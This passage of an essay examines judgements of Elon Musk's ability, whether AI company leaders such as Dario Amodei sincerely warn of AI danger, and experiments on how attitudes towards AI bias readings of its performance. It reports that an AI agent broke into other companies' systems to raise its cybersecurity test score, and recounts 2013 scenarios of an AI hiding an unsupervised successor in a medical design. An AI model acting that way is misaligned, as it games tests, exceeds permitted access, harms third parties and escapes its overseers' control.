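Marcus and the journalist Jesse Singal have different complaints about Musk. Singal, in The Dispatch's *Elon Musk's IQ Is Irrelevant*, explains that when he called Musk dumb he meant the false and absurd things Musk posts online, while fans thought he was denying that Musk could run a company. He thinks Musk's real fault is that he doesn't know what he doesn't know, which no IQ test measures. Marcus thinks Musk makes bad decisions because he overestimates his own intelligence, undervalues other people's expertise, believes his own echo chamber, and underestimates how hard some of his mistakes will be to fix.

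Smith wrote in Noahpinion that Musk was "applying all of the same talents" to the civil service, and Singal objects that this assumes the talents transfer. One of Silver's readers compares Musk to financial traders, who often fail when they move to a new market because their habits suited the old one. Silver suggested another reason on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Poker players say someone is on tilt when emotion spoils his play, usually after losing. Silver thinks winning can also put someone on tilt, especially when a couple of bets that everyone else thought were mad pay off, and he gives Musk as an example.

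DOGE was a good test of this because Musk set the target himself. He promised to cut $2 trillion from the budget in a single year, then lowered the target to $1 trillion. Burgat (2026), in *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess*, reports that DOGE shut down in summer 2026 and that its website claimed $215 billion in total savings. By its own figures, DOGE reached about a fifth of the lower target.

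Those figures are also unreliable. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the $110 billion that DOGE said it had saved on contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026) states that the auditors could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of the savings on grants. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer services at military clinics, although nobody had ended or reduced the contract. Burgat adds that the auditors examined 21 contracts on which DOGE claimed $7.5 billion, and found that the government had taken back $77.8 million, or about 1%. This narrow measure leaves out money that the government had not yet committed and may now never spend. Musk left the government in May 2025, so he shares the blame with whoever maintained the website after that.

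The outcome favours Marcus and Singal over anyone who expected a talent for building companies to produce savings on that scale. Smith's warning holds up better as a warning about damage. He feared that Musk would tear up institutions while opponents reassured themselves that he was a fool, and the government did dismantle USAID, its foreign-aid agency. Someone who relaxed because they expected Musk to fail would have been right about the savings but badly wrong about the aid programmes. Smith doesn't show that many people did relax, though, and Singal mentions several lawsuits against DOGE, so some opponents were clearly resisting.

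Marcus also cited Tesla's share price, which had fallen 44% from its peak of $480, as a sign that investors had begun to doubt Musk's judgement. On 21 October 2026 the shares closed at $386.47, according to 苏, about 44% above the price when Marcus wrote but a fifth below the peak. Share prices move for many reasons, so both changes deserve very little weight, but anyone who counts the fall against Musk should also count the recovery in his favour.

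### Does he tell the truth?

Singal cites a New York Times investigation that found false information in about a third of Musk's posts over one week. This alone doesn't show that he lies, because a careless and credulous person would post falsehoods too. Singal also says that Musk has lied about being a world-class video gamer. Carelessness is a poor explanation for that claim if, as one of Silver's readers alleges, Musk paid other people to play on his accounts.

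Dishonesty can also go together with competence, or even be part of it. TheWrap repeats a story that Musk once put a large fake casing around Zip2's computer to make investors think it was a supercomputer, and that the trick worked. An engineer who has worked for several of the big American carmakers, and has seen Teslas taken apart piece by piece, told Alexander that the cars "just aren't very good". The engineer thinks Musk's genius lies in getting investors to give him unlimited money and making customers believe they are part of something new. This is a criticism of Tesla's engineering, but it also credits Musk with two skills that few people have. Those who call Musk a huckster may be right about his character, but that does not show he is incompetent.

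### What do admirers get wrong?

Musk's admirers often make the opposite mistake and treat success in business as proof of ability at everything. When Singal called Musk dumb, fans replied sarcastically that this must be why he was the richest man in the world, or asked when Singal had last built a rocket. In 2024 Reuters asked Trump about giving Musk an advisory role, and Trump said he would because "He's a very smart guy". Abramson complains, with some justification, that Americans confuse wealth with intelligence.

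Terviö's Finnish data give a rough idea of how well a high income predicts intelligence. The middle half of men in the top 1% of earners had test scores spanning 0.9 standard deviations. If the top 1%'s average is one standard deviation above the population mean, their scores follow a bell curve and the test resembles an IQ test, then about 7% of them have an IQ of 130 or more, compared with about 2% of everybody. About 30% would have an IQ of 110 or less, so if we knew only Musk's income, Abramson's guess would not be surprising. But Musk is a far more extreme case and made his money from shares, so the figures for people like him may be quite different.

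Alexander makes a better argument for Musk's ability, because he relies on more than money. He describes an imaginary man whose father was a successful engineer, who spent hours a day studying engineering as a child, got into a Stanford doctoral programme, and dropped out to found an internet company that did well. If this man now worked at SpaceX, nobody would be surprised that he was a superb engineer. Musk has much the same background, and Alexander says that the $200 billion he made afterwards should hardly make his engineering ability less believable.

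Smith also overstates his case in places. He calls Musk unmatched by any industrialist in American history, and thinks the mathematician Terence Tao could not have built SpaceX with any amount of money. He is probably right about Tao, but the claim is untested.

### Does party decide who thinks him able?

According to Smith, progressives sneered at Musk's intellect in 2025 while Trump and his supporters praised it, so party loyalty is an obvious possible explanation. But some of the most informative judgements cut across party lines. They came from people conceding something they would rather not, who are less likely to be reasoning towards a conclusion they want. Smith praised abilities whose use alarmed him, and Levchin praised a man whose decisions he had often thought stupid. Jessica Riedl, a fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, has designed deficit-reduction plans for Republicans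 and would like to see federal spending cut, but she told Singal that Musk's expertise in technology businesses did not qualify him to redesign the budget.

In 2022, Pew found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats called the other party's members unintelligent, so party probably influences views of Musk's ability too. A poll showing that Republicans like him and Democrats don't would not prove this, because people can dislike him for his politics and still think he is able. A better survey would ask the same people, before and after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, how good he is at running companies, separately from whether they like him. His record of building rockets hardly changed that summer, so if Democrats' opinion of it fell sharply while Republicans' rose, politics would be by far the most likely reason.

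## Are AI company leaders sincere when they warn of danger?

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could be catastrophic, people are more likely to question his honesty than his ability. Arguments about Elon Musk, by contrast, are mostly about his ability.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Companies rarely tell the public that their product might kill everyone, so it is not surprising that many people looked for a hidden motive.

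### Three suspicions

One suspicion is that warning of danger is good advertising. A customer may think that a machine clever enough to wipe out humanity is also clever enough to do his company's accounts. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, cites two writers who see the warnings this way. Ryan Broderick wrote that "the AI industry wants us to keep talking about AI like this". The financial columnist Matt Levine has repeatedly pointed out that calling his technology powerful enough to end the world is a very good sales pitch for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

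Another charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer problems, such as plagiarism, water use or the companies' own power. Matt Stoller, an American writer on monopolies, made a version of this charge in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). He wrote that AI executives "have engineered a slow-motion panic", and the essay's subtitle describes "letting the people building AI decide how they're governed" as the more immediate danger.

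Stoller's title also contains the most popular suspicion, regulatory capture. If the public comes to think that only a few trusted companies can safely build powerful AI, the law may shut out everybody else. Stoller suggests these companies might want this because they compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese models, and probably make no profit. He also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation of several trillion dollars, which would make many of its worried employees rich. He grants that the technology is improving and that some dangerous things have happened.

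These suspicions don't fit together very well. An advertiser wants to impress customers without frightening the government enough to ban the product. Someone trying to avoid regulation by changing the subject would be unwise to pick one that makes people demand regulation, unless he expects rules about remote dangers to replace rules about present ones.

The blogger Scott Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander is an AI-risk advocate, so this conclusion suits him, just as the opposite one suits people who dislike the companies.

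### Are researchers outside the companies as worried?

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad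 ones. Alexander's "over half" is therefore in line with the 2023 round, but the typical respondent was hopeful while also seeing a serious risk.

People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were.

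"Just as concerned" also slightly overstates the survey's findings. The question Alexander quotes has no deadline, whereas Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Stoller quotes, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at 10%. An academic could give 10% for all of future history and 1% for the next ten years. So the survey is good evidence that the fear is common outside the companies, but weaker evidence that outsiders think the danger is as close.

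Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, and Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If warnings of doom were simply a good way to sell AI, LeCun would have as much reason as anyone to issue them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also rejected the call to slow down, though a slowdown might cost him more sales than publicity from the warnings would bring.

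None of this rules out regulatory capture, because a company can exploit a fear that half the field honestly holds. But Amodei is a scientist who has worked in AI since 2014. If about half of AI researchers see a substantial risk of catastrophe, there is roughly an even chance that he does too, before we consider his motives.

### What did Amodei say in 2013?

Alexander says that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. His earliest evidence is a transcript that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which studies the danger from superintelligent AI, published of a meeting about its strategy on 27 October 2013. Its director and its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky met three outsiders, including Amodei, who was then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

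Amodei took the subject seriously enough to argue about it for hours, but he spent most of that time doubting MIRI's scenarios. Yudkowsky described an AI that passes 10,000 tests because it makes people happy, when it really aims to produce smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", and MIRI wrote in its summary that he found this class of failure implausible. He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some cruder mistake about how the world works and so never become a threat.

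In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people ask an AI for a cure for malaria, and the AI's design for the cure contains the seed of a second, unsupervised AI, labelled as something harmless. Amodei thought that tools for reading the first AI's internal state ought to catch this. He agreed that an AI could in principle pursue any goal, however pointless, but expected good design to reduce the risks a great deal.

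Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing the end of the world long before he could profit from it, but wrong that Amodei was giving the same warnings then, because in 2013 he was mostly sceptical of them.

Amodei's record from 2016 onwards is more useful to Alexander's case. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. In July 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped to get competing organisations to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. The coalition would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Amodei already worked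 for an AI company by then, but urging its president to avoid a race would have done little to promote it. The plan also resembles the one he published nine years later, when he asked governments and companies to manage the pace of AI together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 in the hope of curing diseases, and quickly came to understand that AI would also bring serious risks. But he had already heard the argument for those risks, at length, the year before.

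The 2013 transcript fits one part of Amodei's present view rather well. He still writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he continues to build AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief is certainly convenient for him, since the head of an AI company would probably like AI to be dangerous enough to need careful builders and safe enough for them to build. But he already leaned towards believing that good design could handle the danger in 2013, when he had nothing to gain from it, so self-interest need not have created that belief.

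Self-interest may have protected the belief since then. In Andrew Little's model, people distort their beliefs most where they are most uncertain, and nobody knows how large the risk from AI is. A man who sincerely reached a view at 30 can still hold it at 43 partly because he would lose a lot by giving it up. His early sincerity is therefore evidence of how he formed the belief, but not of why he has kept it or which parts he emphasises in public.

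### Would a plot make sense?

Recent events give Alexander's third argument some support. If a company convinces a government that its product is dangerous, the government may restrict it. According to Parekh, in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well.

A company that wants to capture its regulators would usually want one mild national law that overrides stricter local ones and protects it from lawsuits. In November Amodei asked for nearly the reverse. He wants the government to be able to block a model's release, and even its training. He wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying the rules should not shield a company that causes harm. But he also wants compulsory testing, audits and outside evaluators with employee-level access, which a company with billions of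 dollars can afford more easily than a small rival can. Someone who worried only about safety might well propose the same requirements, so this part of the plan is consistent with both sincere concern and an attempt at regulatory capture.

The argument that a plot would be stupid doesn't rule one out, because people do stupid things. Altman or Amodei might have expected the publicity without foreseeing the ban. Warnings also bring some rewards. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, so that those companies will copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It may well improve the industry, but it also means that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire people. Amodei could benefit from that reputation and still be sincere about the danger.

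### What does a six-week delay cost?

Leaders can easily give warnings they do not believe, so it makes sense to look at what their companies do. An act is evidence that a leader believes his warnings if someone who did not believe them would be less willing to do it, which usually means it has to involve a sacrifice.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic had decided it needed better alignment and security for the next generation of models, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

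Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland's group thinks this would matter more if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because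 researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who shares the fear of AI, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

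The forecasters' two or three days measure how much the delay helps the world, not how much it costs Anthropic. A company could lose a lot of money by releasing a model six weeks late and still barely change the date on which somebody builds a dangerous one. The cost to the company is what matters for judging sincerity, and it is hard to estimate from outside. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors at least were not alarmed. One morning's trading is weak evidence, as it was with Tesla, but it does not support the idea that caution is expensive.

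Outsiders also can't easily check why a company delays something. A training run may start late because the chips arrived late, for example. After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". If companies let outside evaluators work inside them, announcements of delays could be much better evidence of sincerity.

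OpenAI has also paused training. In July 2026 an AI agent, acting on its own, broke into other companies' computer systems to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. But a company might pause for a while after such a breach even if its chief executive had never thought about extinction.

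### If they believe it, why don't they stop?

The most common objection to the warnings is that anyone who really believed them would stop building AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this objection among the complaints about a statement that employees of the leading AI companies signed in July.

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 AI company employees wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. A leader in that position may keep building whether or not they are frightened.

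The answer is reasonable, but an insincere leader would choose the same excuse. Signing a statement takes almost no effort, and this one committed no company to anything, since it asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down. The prisoner's dilemma justifies not stopping altogether better than it justifies not taking less drastic steps, and Anthropic was able to delay a training run without waiting for anybody else.

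In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that Anthropic's talk of a coordinated slowdown was not "a genuine call to slow down", and that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". He was partly right, since in November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though by then Amodei was asking for something slower than full speed. But Giansiracusa was judging whether Amodei wants to slow down, and a person can sincerely think AI is dangerous and still want very much to build it.

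### Working out the odds

Amodei could be *sincere*, *strategic* or *both*. If he is sincere, he believes his warnings, and the company's interests do not influence what he says. If he is strategic, he does not believe them and issues them because they benefit the company. If he is both, he believes them, but the company's interests also influence when he speaks and what remedies he proposes.

The table gives rough guesses, which are invented, of how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis.

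| Evidence | Sincere | Strategic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| He debated AI risk in 2013 and worked on it from 2016 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| He wants laws that could block his own models and would not shield him from lawsuits | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| His company keeps building more capable models | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| His call for a slowdown came shortly before his company first sold shares to the public | 30% | 50% | 50% |
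| His company delayed a training run by six weeks | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The fourth row is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because the summer's incidents also gave sincere people reasons to speak up in September. The delay counts for little in the fifth row because it seems to have been a fairly small sacrifice.

Multiplying down each column gives about 1.3% for sincere, 0.27% for strategic and 2.7% for both. So the evidence favours "both" over "sincere" by about 2 to 1, and over "strategic" by 10 to 1.

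To judge only whether Amodei believes the warnings, we can average the first and last figures, which gives 2%, and divide by 0.27%. The likelihood ratio is about 7.4 in favour of belief. Someone who starts with even odds, as the survey of researchers suggests, should end up about 88% confident that he believes them. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 against, as Stoller's readers may, should end up at 65%.

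Without the first row, the ratio falls from 7.4 to about 1.2. Someone who finds the 2013 conversation too doubtful in tone to count for much might say a strategic person would have had that early record 20% of the time instead of 10%. The ratio would then be 3.7, and someone who starts with even odds should end at 79%. For a chief executive with no early record of worrying about AI, the other evidence would hardly change anyone's mind. Alexander's best argument is therefore about Amodei, and it does not automatically cover every leader who agreed with him that Saturday in September.

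The calculation also treats the rows as independent, which they aren't quite. A strategist who had decided to look cautious would probably both propose strict laws and announce a delay, so the two together are weaker evidence than the table implies.

The delay by itself has a likelihood ratio of 35/20, or 1.75, in favour of belief. Had Anthropic not delayed, the ratio would have been 65/80, or about 0.8, which is slight evidence against belief. Critics who call a delay a publicity stunt and the lack of one proof of hypocrisy make the same mistake as the Musk heckler. So do admirers who credit every delay to conscience and blame every launch on competition.

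Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

### Sincere and mistaken

Karpf agrees that the warnings are more than marketing. "These guys do believe what they are saying," he writes of people in the AI industry, but he thinks this is no reason for the rest of us to believe them. He sees them as ideologues rather than impartial experts, members of a close-knit community who have talked one another into an extreme view. Hanlon's razor would favour this explanation over the three suspicions, because it implies that the leaders are mistaken, not deceitful.

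But Karpf does not trust them either. He expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to say whatever suits them at the moment and to drop any promise that becomes inconvenient, because each has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company getting there first. This view is close to "both" in the table. Someone could therefore believe a leader is sincere without being more willing to let him write the rules.

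The survey is evidence against his account of where the belief comes from. Most of the 1,580 researchers were academics at ordinary conferences, and over half of them put the risk at 10% or more, so a single community can't explain all of the fear. It might still explain why people inside the companies think the danger is so near. If the 1,386 signatories have mostly persuaded one another, their signatures are weaker evidence than 1,386 independent opinions would be.

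Even if Karpf is right about how AI company leaders came to believe that AI is dangerous, they could still be right, since people can pick up true beliefs from their friends. But his argument does weaken their belief as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the companies would come to fear AI 90% of the time if it really were that dangerous, and 60% of the time if it were not, because of the people around them. Their sincere fear would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 14%.

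If that person later discovers that the insiders were lying, he should go back to 10%, but no lower. Their lie would be evidence of safety only if they would have been less likely to tell it if the danger were real. Even if Stoller is entirely right about the companies' motives, the machines could still be dangerous, in which case it would matter even more who writes the rules.

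## Do attitudes to AI change how people read evidence of what it can do?

Anyone can look up an AI system's test results, unlike a chief executive's sincerity, but how people interpret those results seems to depend partly on what they already think of AI.

### A table with one right answer

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, showed German adults the results of an imaginary evaluation and asked which of two methods had performed better. One table concerned applications for parking permits:

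| Who processed the application | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The AI did better, satisfying 202 of 243 applicants (83%), while the clerks satisfied 348 of 446 (78%). The clerks satisfied more people in total, but they also handled more applications.

Each participant saw one of four versions, chosen at random. Two had the labels above, with the AI ahead in one and the clerks ahead in the other. The other two had the same numbers but compared "Municipality A" with "Municipality B", which shows how well people do the arithmetic when AI isn't involved.

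A second experiment used the same design for two more serious topics. One table compared test drives of conventional and self-driving cars. Conventional cars had a dangerous incident in 75 of 298 drives (25%), and self-driving cars in 21 of 128 (16%). The other table compared how well psychiatric experts and an AI program predicted whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release. The first experiment had 1,692 participants and the second 2,464, and the researchers registered both in advance. Before seeing a table, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on their attitudes to AI, which covers both beliefs, such as that AI makes errors, and feelings, such as that it is sinister. They also said whether the government should regulate AI more strictly.

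In the parking experiment, compared with people who saw neutral labels, people with strong attitudes were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it matched their attitudes, and more than 20 points less likely when it clashed with them. Attitudes made no difference when the labels were neutral. The effect was similarly strong for cars. For reoffending, people did much worse when the right answer clashed with their attitudes, but not clearly better when it matched them. All these figures describe people at the far ends of the attitude scale, so the effect would be smaller for people with mild views.

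Views on regulation mattered less. They had no clear effect for parking permits and a small, doubtful one for cars. For reoffending, people were up to 15 percentage points less likely to choose the right answer when it clashed with those views. But Hemesath and Tepe measured views on regulation with a single statement, because answers to their full set of statements hardly correlated with one another. The effects were stronger when they used a different statement, that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves. The weak result for regulation may therefore be partly due to the wording.

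This evidence meets two of the four conditions for showing motivated reasoning, because everybody judged the same numbers and their errors leaned towards the answer that suited their attitudes. It is less clear that the researchers met the condition of changing only what people want to be true, because the word "AI" also changes what people expect.

Suppose Greta is fairly sure that conventional cars complete a drive without a dangerous incident 10 percentage points more often than self-driving ones, and expects that guess to be off by about 4 points. The table shows self-driving cars ahead by nearly 9 points, but it covers so few drives that this gap is also typically off by about 4 points. Under the formula that Druckman and McGrath use, she should give her guess and the table roughly equal weight, which leaves conventional cars ahead by about one point. She could then honestly tick "Conventional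 automobiles are more reliable than self-driving cars", although the table shows the reverse. Because the question began "Based on this information", she would be answering a slightly different question from the one asked, as people often do.

The size of the effect fits this explanation. On average, participants in the parking experiment chose the right answer only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Suppose that 40% of the most opinionated people ignored the numbers and chose the answer that matched their beliefs, while the rest guessed. As a group, they would be right 70% of the time when the correct answer matched their beliefs and 30% of the time when it didn't, which is 20 points above and below chance.

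Nobody paid participants for correct answers, either, so some may have been expressing their opinion of AI instead of answering as accurately as they could. The experiments are good evidence that attitudes affect what people report after reading plain numbers, but weaker evidence that people misread the numbers because they wanted to. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that people may treat such a table as a claim from a source they distrust and give it less weight. They propose testing this by attributing the same table to an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

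### Two essays, one by a machine

Essays don't have a single right answer that readers can calculate. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave students at a Chinese university two short texts on why Chinese children lack critical thinking. Both came from versions of one student's paper. He had produced the first with Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, and had written the second himself. The AI's text was clearly organised, but it skipped steps in its reasoning and contained invented evidence. The student's text was fluent and vivid, but opinionated and not very logical.

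In the first part of the study, 129 students scored the quality of the argument in each text from 1 to 5 and explained their scores. The AI's text averaged about 3.5 and the student's about 3.9. More than nine in ten correctly guessed which text was the AI's.

In explaining their scores, students who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence without noticing that the AI had made it up. Those who preferred the human text mistook its smoothness for logic and called the AI's clearly structured text incoherent. Admirers and doubters of AI therefore both missed faults in the text they preferred. Students who gave both texts the same score were more likely to mention good and bad points of each.

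In the second part, Cun and colleagues measured attitudes with 23 questions and analysed the answers of 204 students. Beliefs about AI's logic had the clearest link with how students scored the two texts, while beliefs about its style had no statistically significant link. They conclude that students were judging the text by what they already thought of AI's reasoning.

The numbers don't give that conclusion enough support. The estimated effect of beliefs about style was more than half as large as that of beliefs about logic, and the margins of error overlap a lot, so the study doesn't establish that only one of them matters. The results are also contradictory, because the published averages show that students who scored the AI's text higher had a slightly *lower* opinion of AI's logic (3.46 against 3.76 on a 6-point scale). The columns may be mislabelled. The statement on preregistration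 and ethics approval names University College London and the University of Exeter, which have no other connection with the study, so it would be unwise to treat the study as preregistered.

Even with clean numbers, the design could not separate motivated reasoning from honest disagreement, because the researchers did not change anyone's attitude to AI. A student who had often caught chatbots reasoning badly would have good grounds for expecting it here, and a student who had just read a poor AI text might think less of AI afterwards. The students' comments are still useful, because an invented source is a fault whatever one thinks of AI, and the people who liked the text best overlooked it.

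### When AI is a competitor

Neither study explains why someone would want AI to be bad at something. Jiaqian Wang, at the National University of Singapore, suggests that some people believe humans and AI are in a *zero-sum* contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, reports ten studies in which this belief made people more averse to AI because they felt it threatened human identity. They defended themselves by denying that AI was competent and by refusing to identify with it.

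The effect was stronger when AI was superior and when the task was one that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task was dangerous. This pattern is what one would expect from wounded pride. If people were only judging ability, better performance should make them less dismissive of AI, not more. And danger has little to do with how good a machine is at a job, though it does affect whether anyone minds losing the job to it. (Few people feel diminished by a robot that defuses bombs.)

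If the pattern holds for the denial of competence specifically, Wang's ten studies are some of the best evidence that people underrate AI because they want to. But the studies have so far appeared as a conference poster in May 2026, with a one-paragraph abstract that gives no sample or effect sizes. It is unclear whether participants saw the same evidence of AI's ability, which is a basic requirement for a test of motivated reasoning. Doubting an AI's competence is also denial only if the AI is competent at the task in question.

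A translator whose clients have switched to AI has good reason to see it as a competitor. She would be wrong to conclude that it translates badly, since losing clients to it is, if anything, a sign that it translates well enough for them. The chess player Dora made the same mistake about Erik. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, study a related belief, that people lose autonomy as machines gain it.

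Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, tested whether the threat people feel from AI depends on how well it performs. They showed 138 people a short video that was either flawless or had errors typical of AI video, and told them that either a human or an AI had made it. People felt worse when they thought an AI had made it, but the errors made no clear difference. People seem to have reacted to the maker regardless of the quality of the work. But with only about 35 people for each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the errors. It also measured feelings and willingness to use AI, so it doesn't show whether anyone thought the video was worse.

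Some studies find that people prefer humans to AI, while others find the opposite. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *AI aversion or appreciation?* because of these conflicting findings.

### Good pictures by unknown hands

The effect of a label on people's opinion of the same work is easier to measure. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people and found that participants rated creative writing lower if they thought an AI had written it or helped write it. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. "Nothing reliably reduced the bias," Berg says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

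These experiments meet the first condition very well, since the words were identical. But a lower rating is not necessarily an error. Readers rated the AI's work lower mainly because it seemed less authentic, and someone may reasonably care whether a poem about grief comes from a person who has grieved. The lower ratings show that people value AI's writing less, but not that they misjudge how well AI can write.

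Outside experiments, people often have to guess whether a human or an AI made something, and their guesses can help them keep a low opinion of AI. In 2024 Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers which ones a human had made. More than 11,000 people took part, and the typical person got 60% right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers and found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. They allowed for differences between pictures and between people, and the link held for all 50 pictures.

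People with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI pictures as favourites less often than its greatest fans did (47% against 60%). When they did choose one, they were more likely than the fans to believe that a human had made it. At every level of opinion, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture as their favourite and thought a human had made it.

This could happen without any wish to think badly of AI. Suppose Hanna believes that 60% of human pictures and 20% of AI pictures are good enough to move her, and that about half the pictures she sees are by AI. If a picture moves her, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of a human artist, so she should be 75% sure that a human made it. That reasoning is correct, but if she then counts the picture as another example of human talent, she is using her opinion of AI to sort the evidence and then treating the result as support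 for that opinion. Pictures online rarely come with reliable labels, so she may never find out whether a human made this one.

Chen and colleagues list other possible explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they already think a human made it, or they may just want their answers to be consistent. They may also see something in a picture, such as a sense of intention, that makes them both like it and think a human made it. The data can't fully separate these explanations. The researchers found the same link in an earlier experiment on poetry, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. On average, readers rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones, and the higher they rated a poem, the more likely they were to think a human wrote it.

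### Old information

People can also underrate AI because they last looked at it a year ago. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) points out that the robots in older research on robot aversion lacked some human abilities, so a low opinion of them may have been a reasonable inference.

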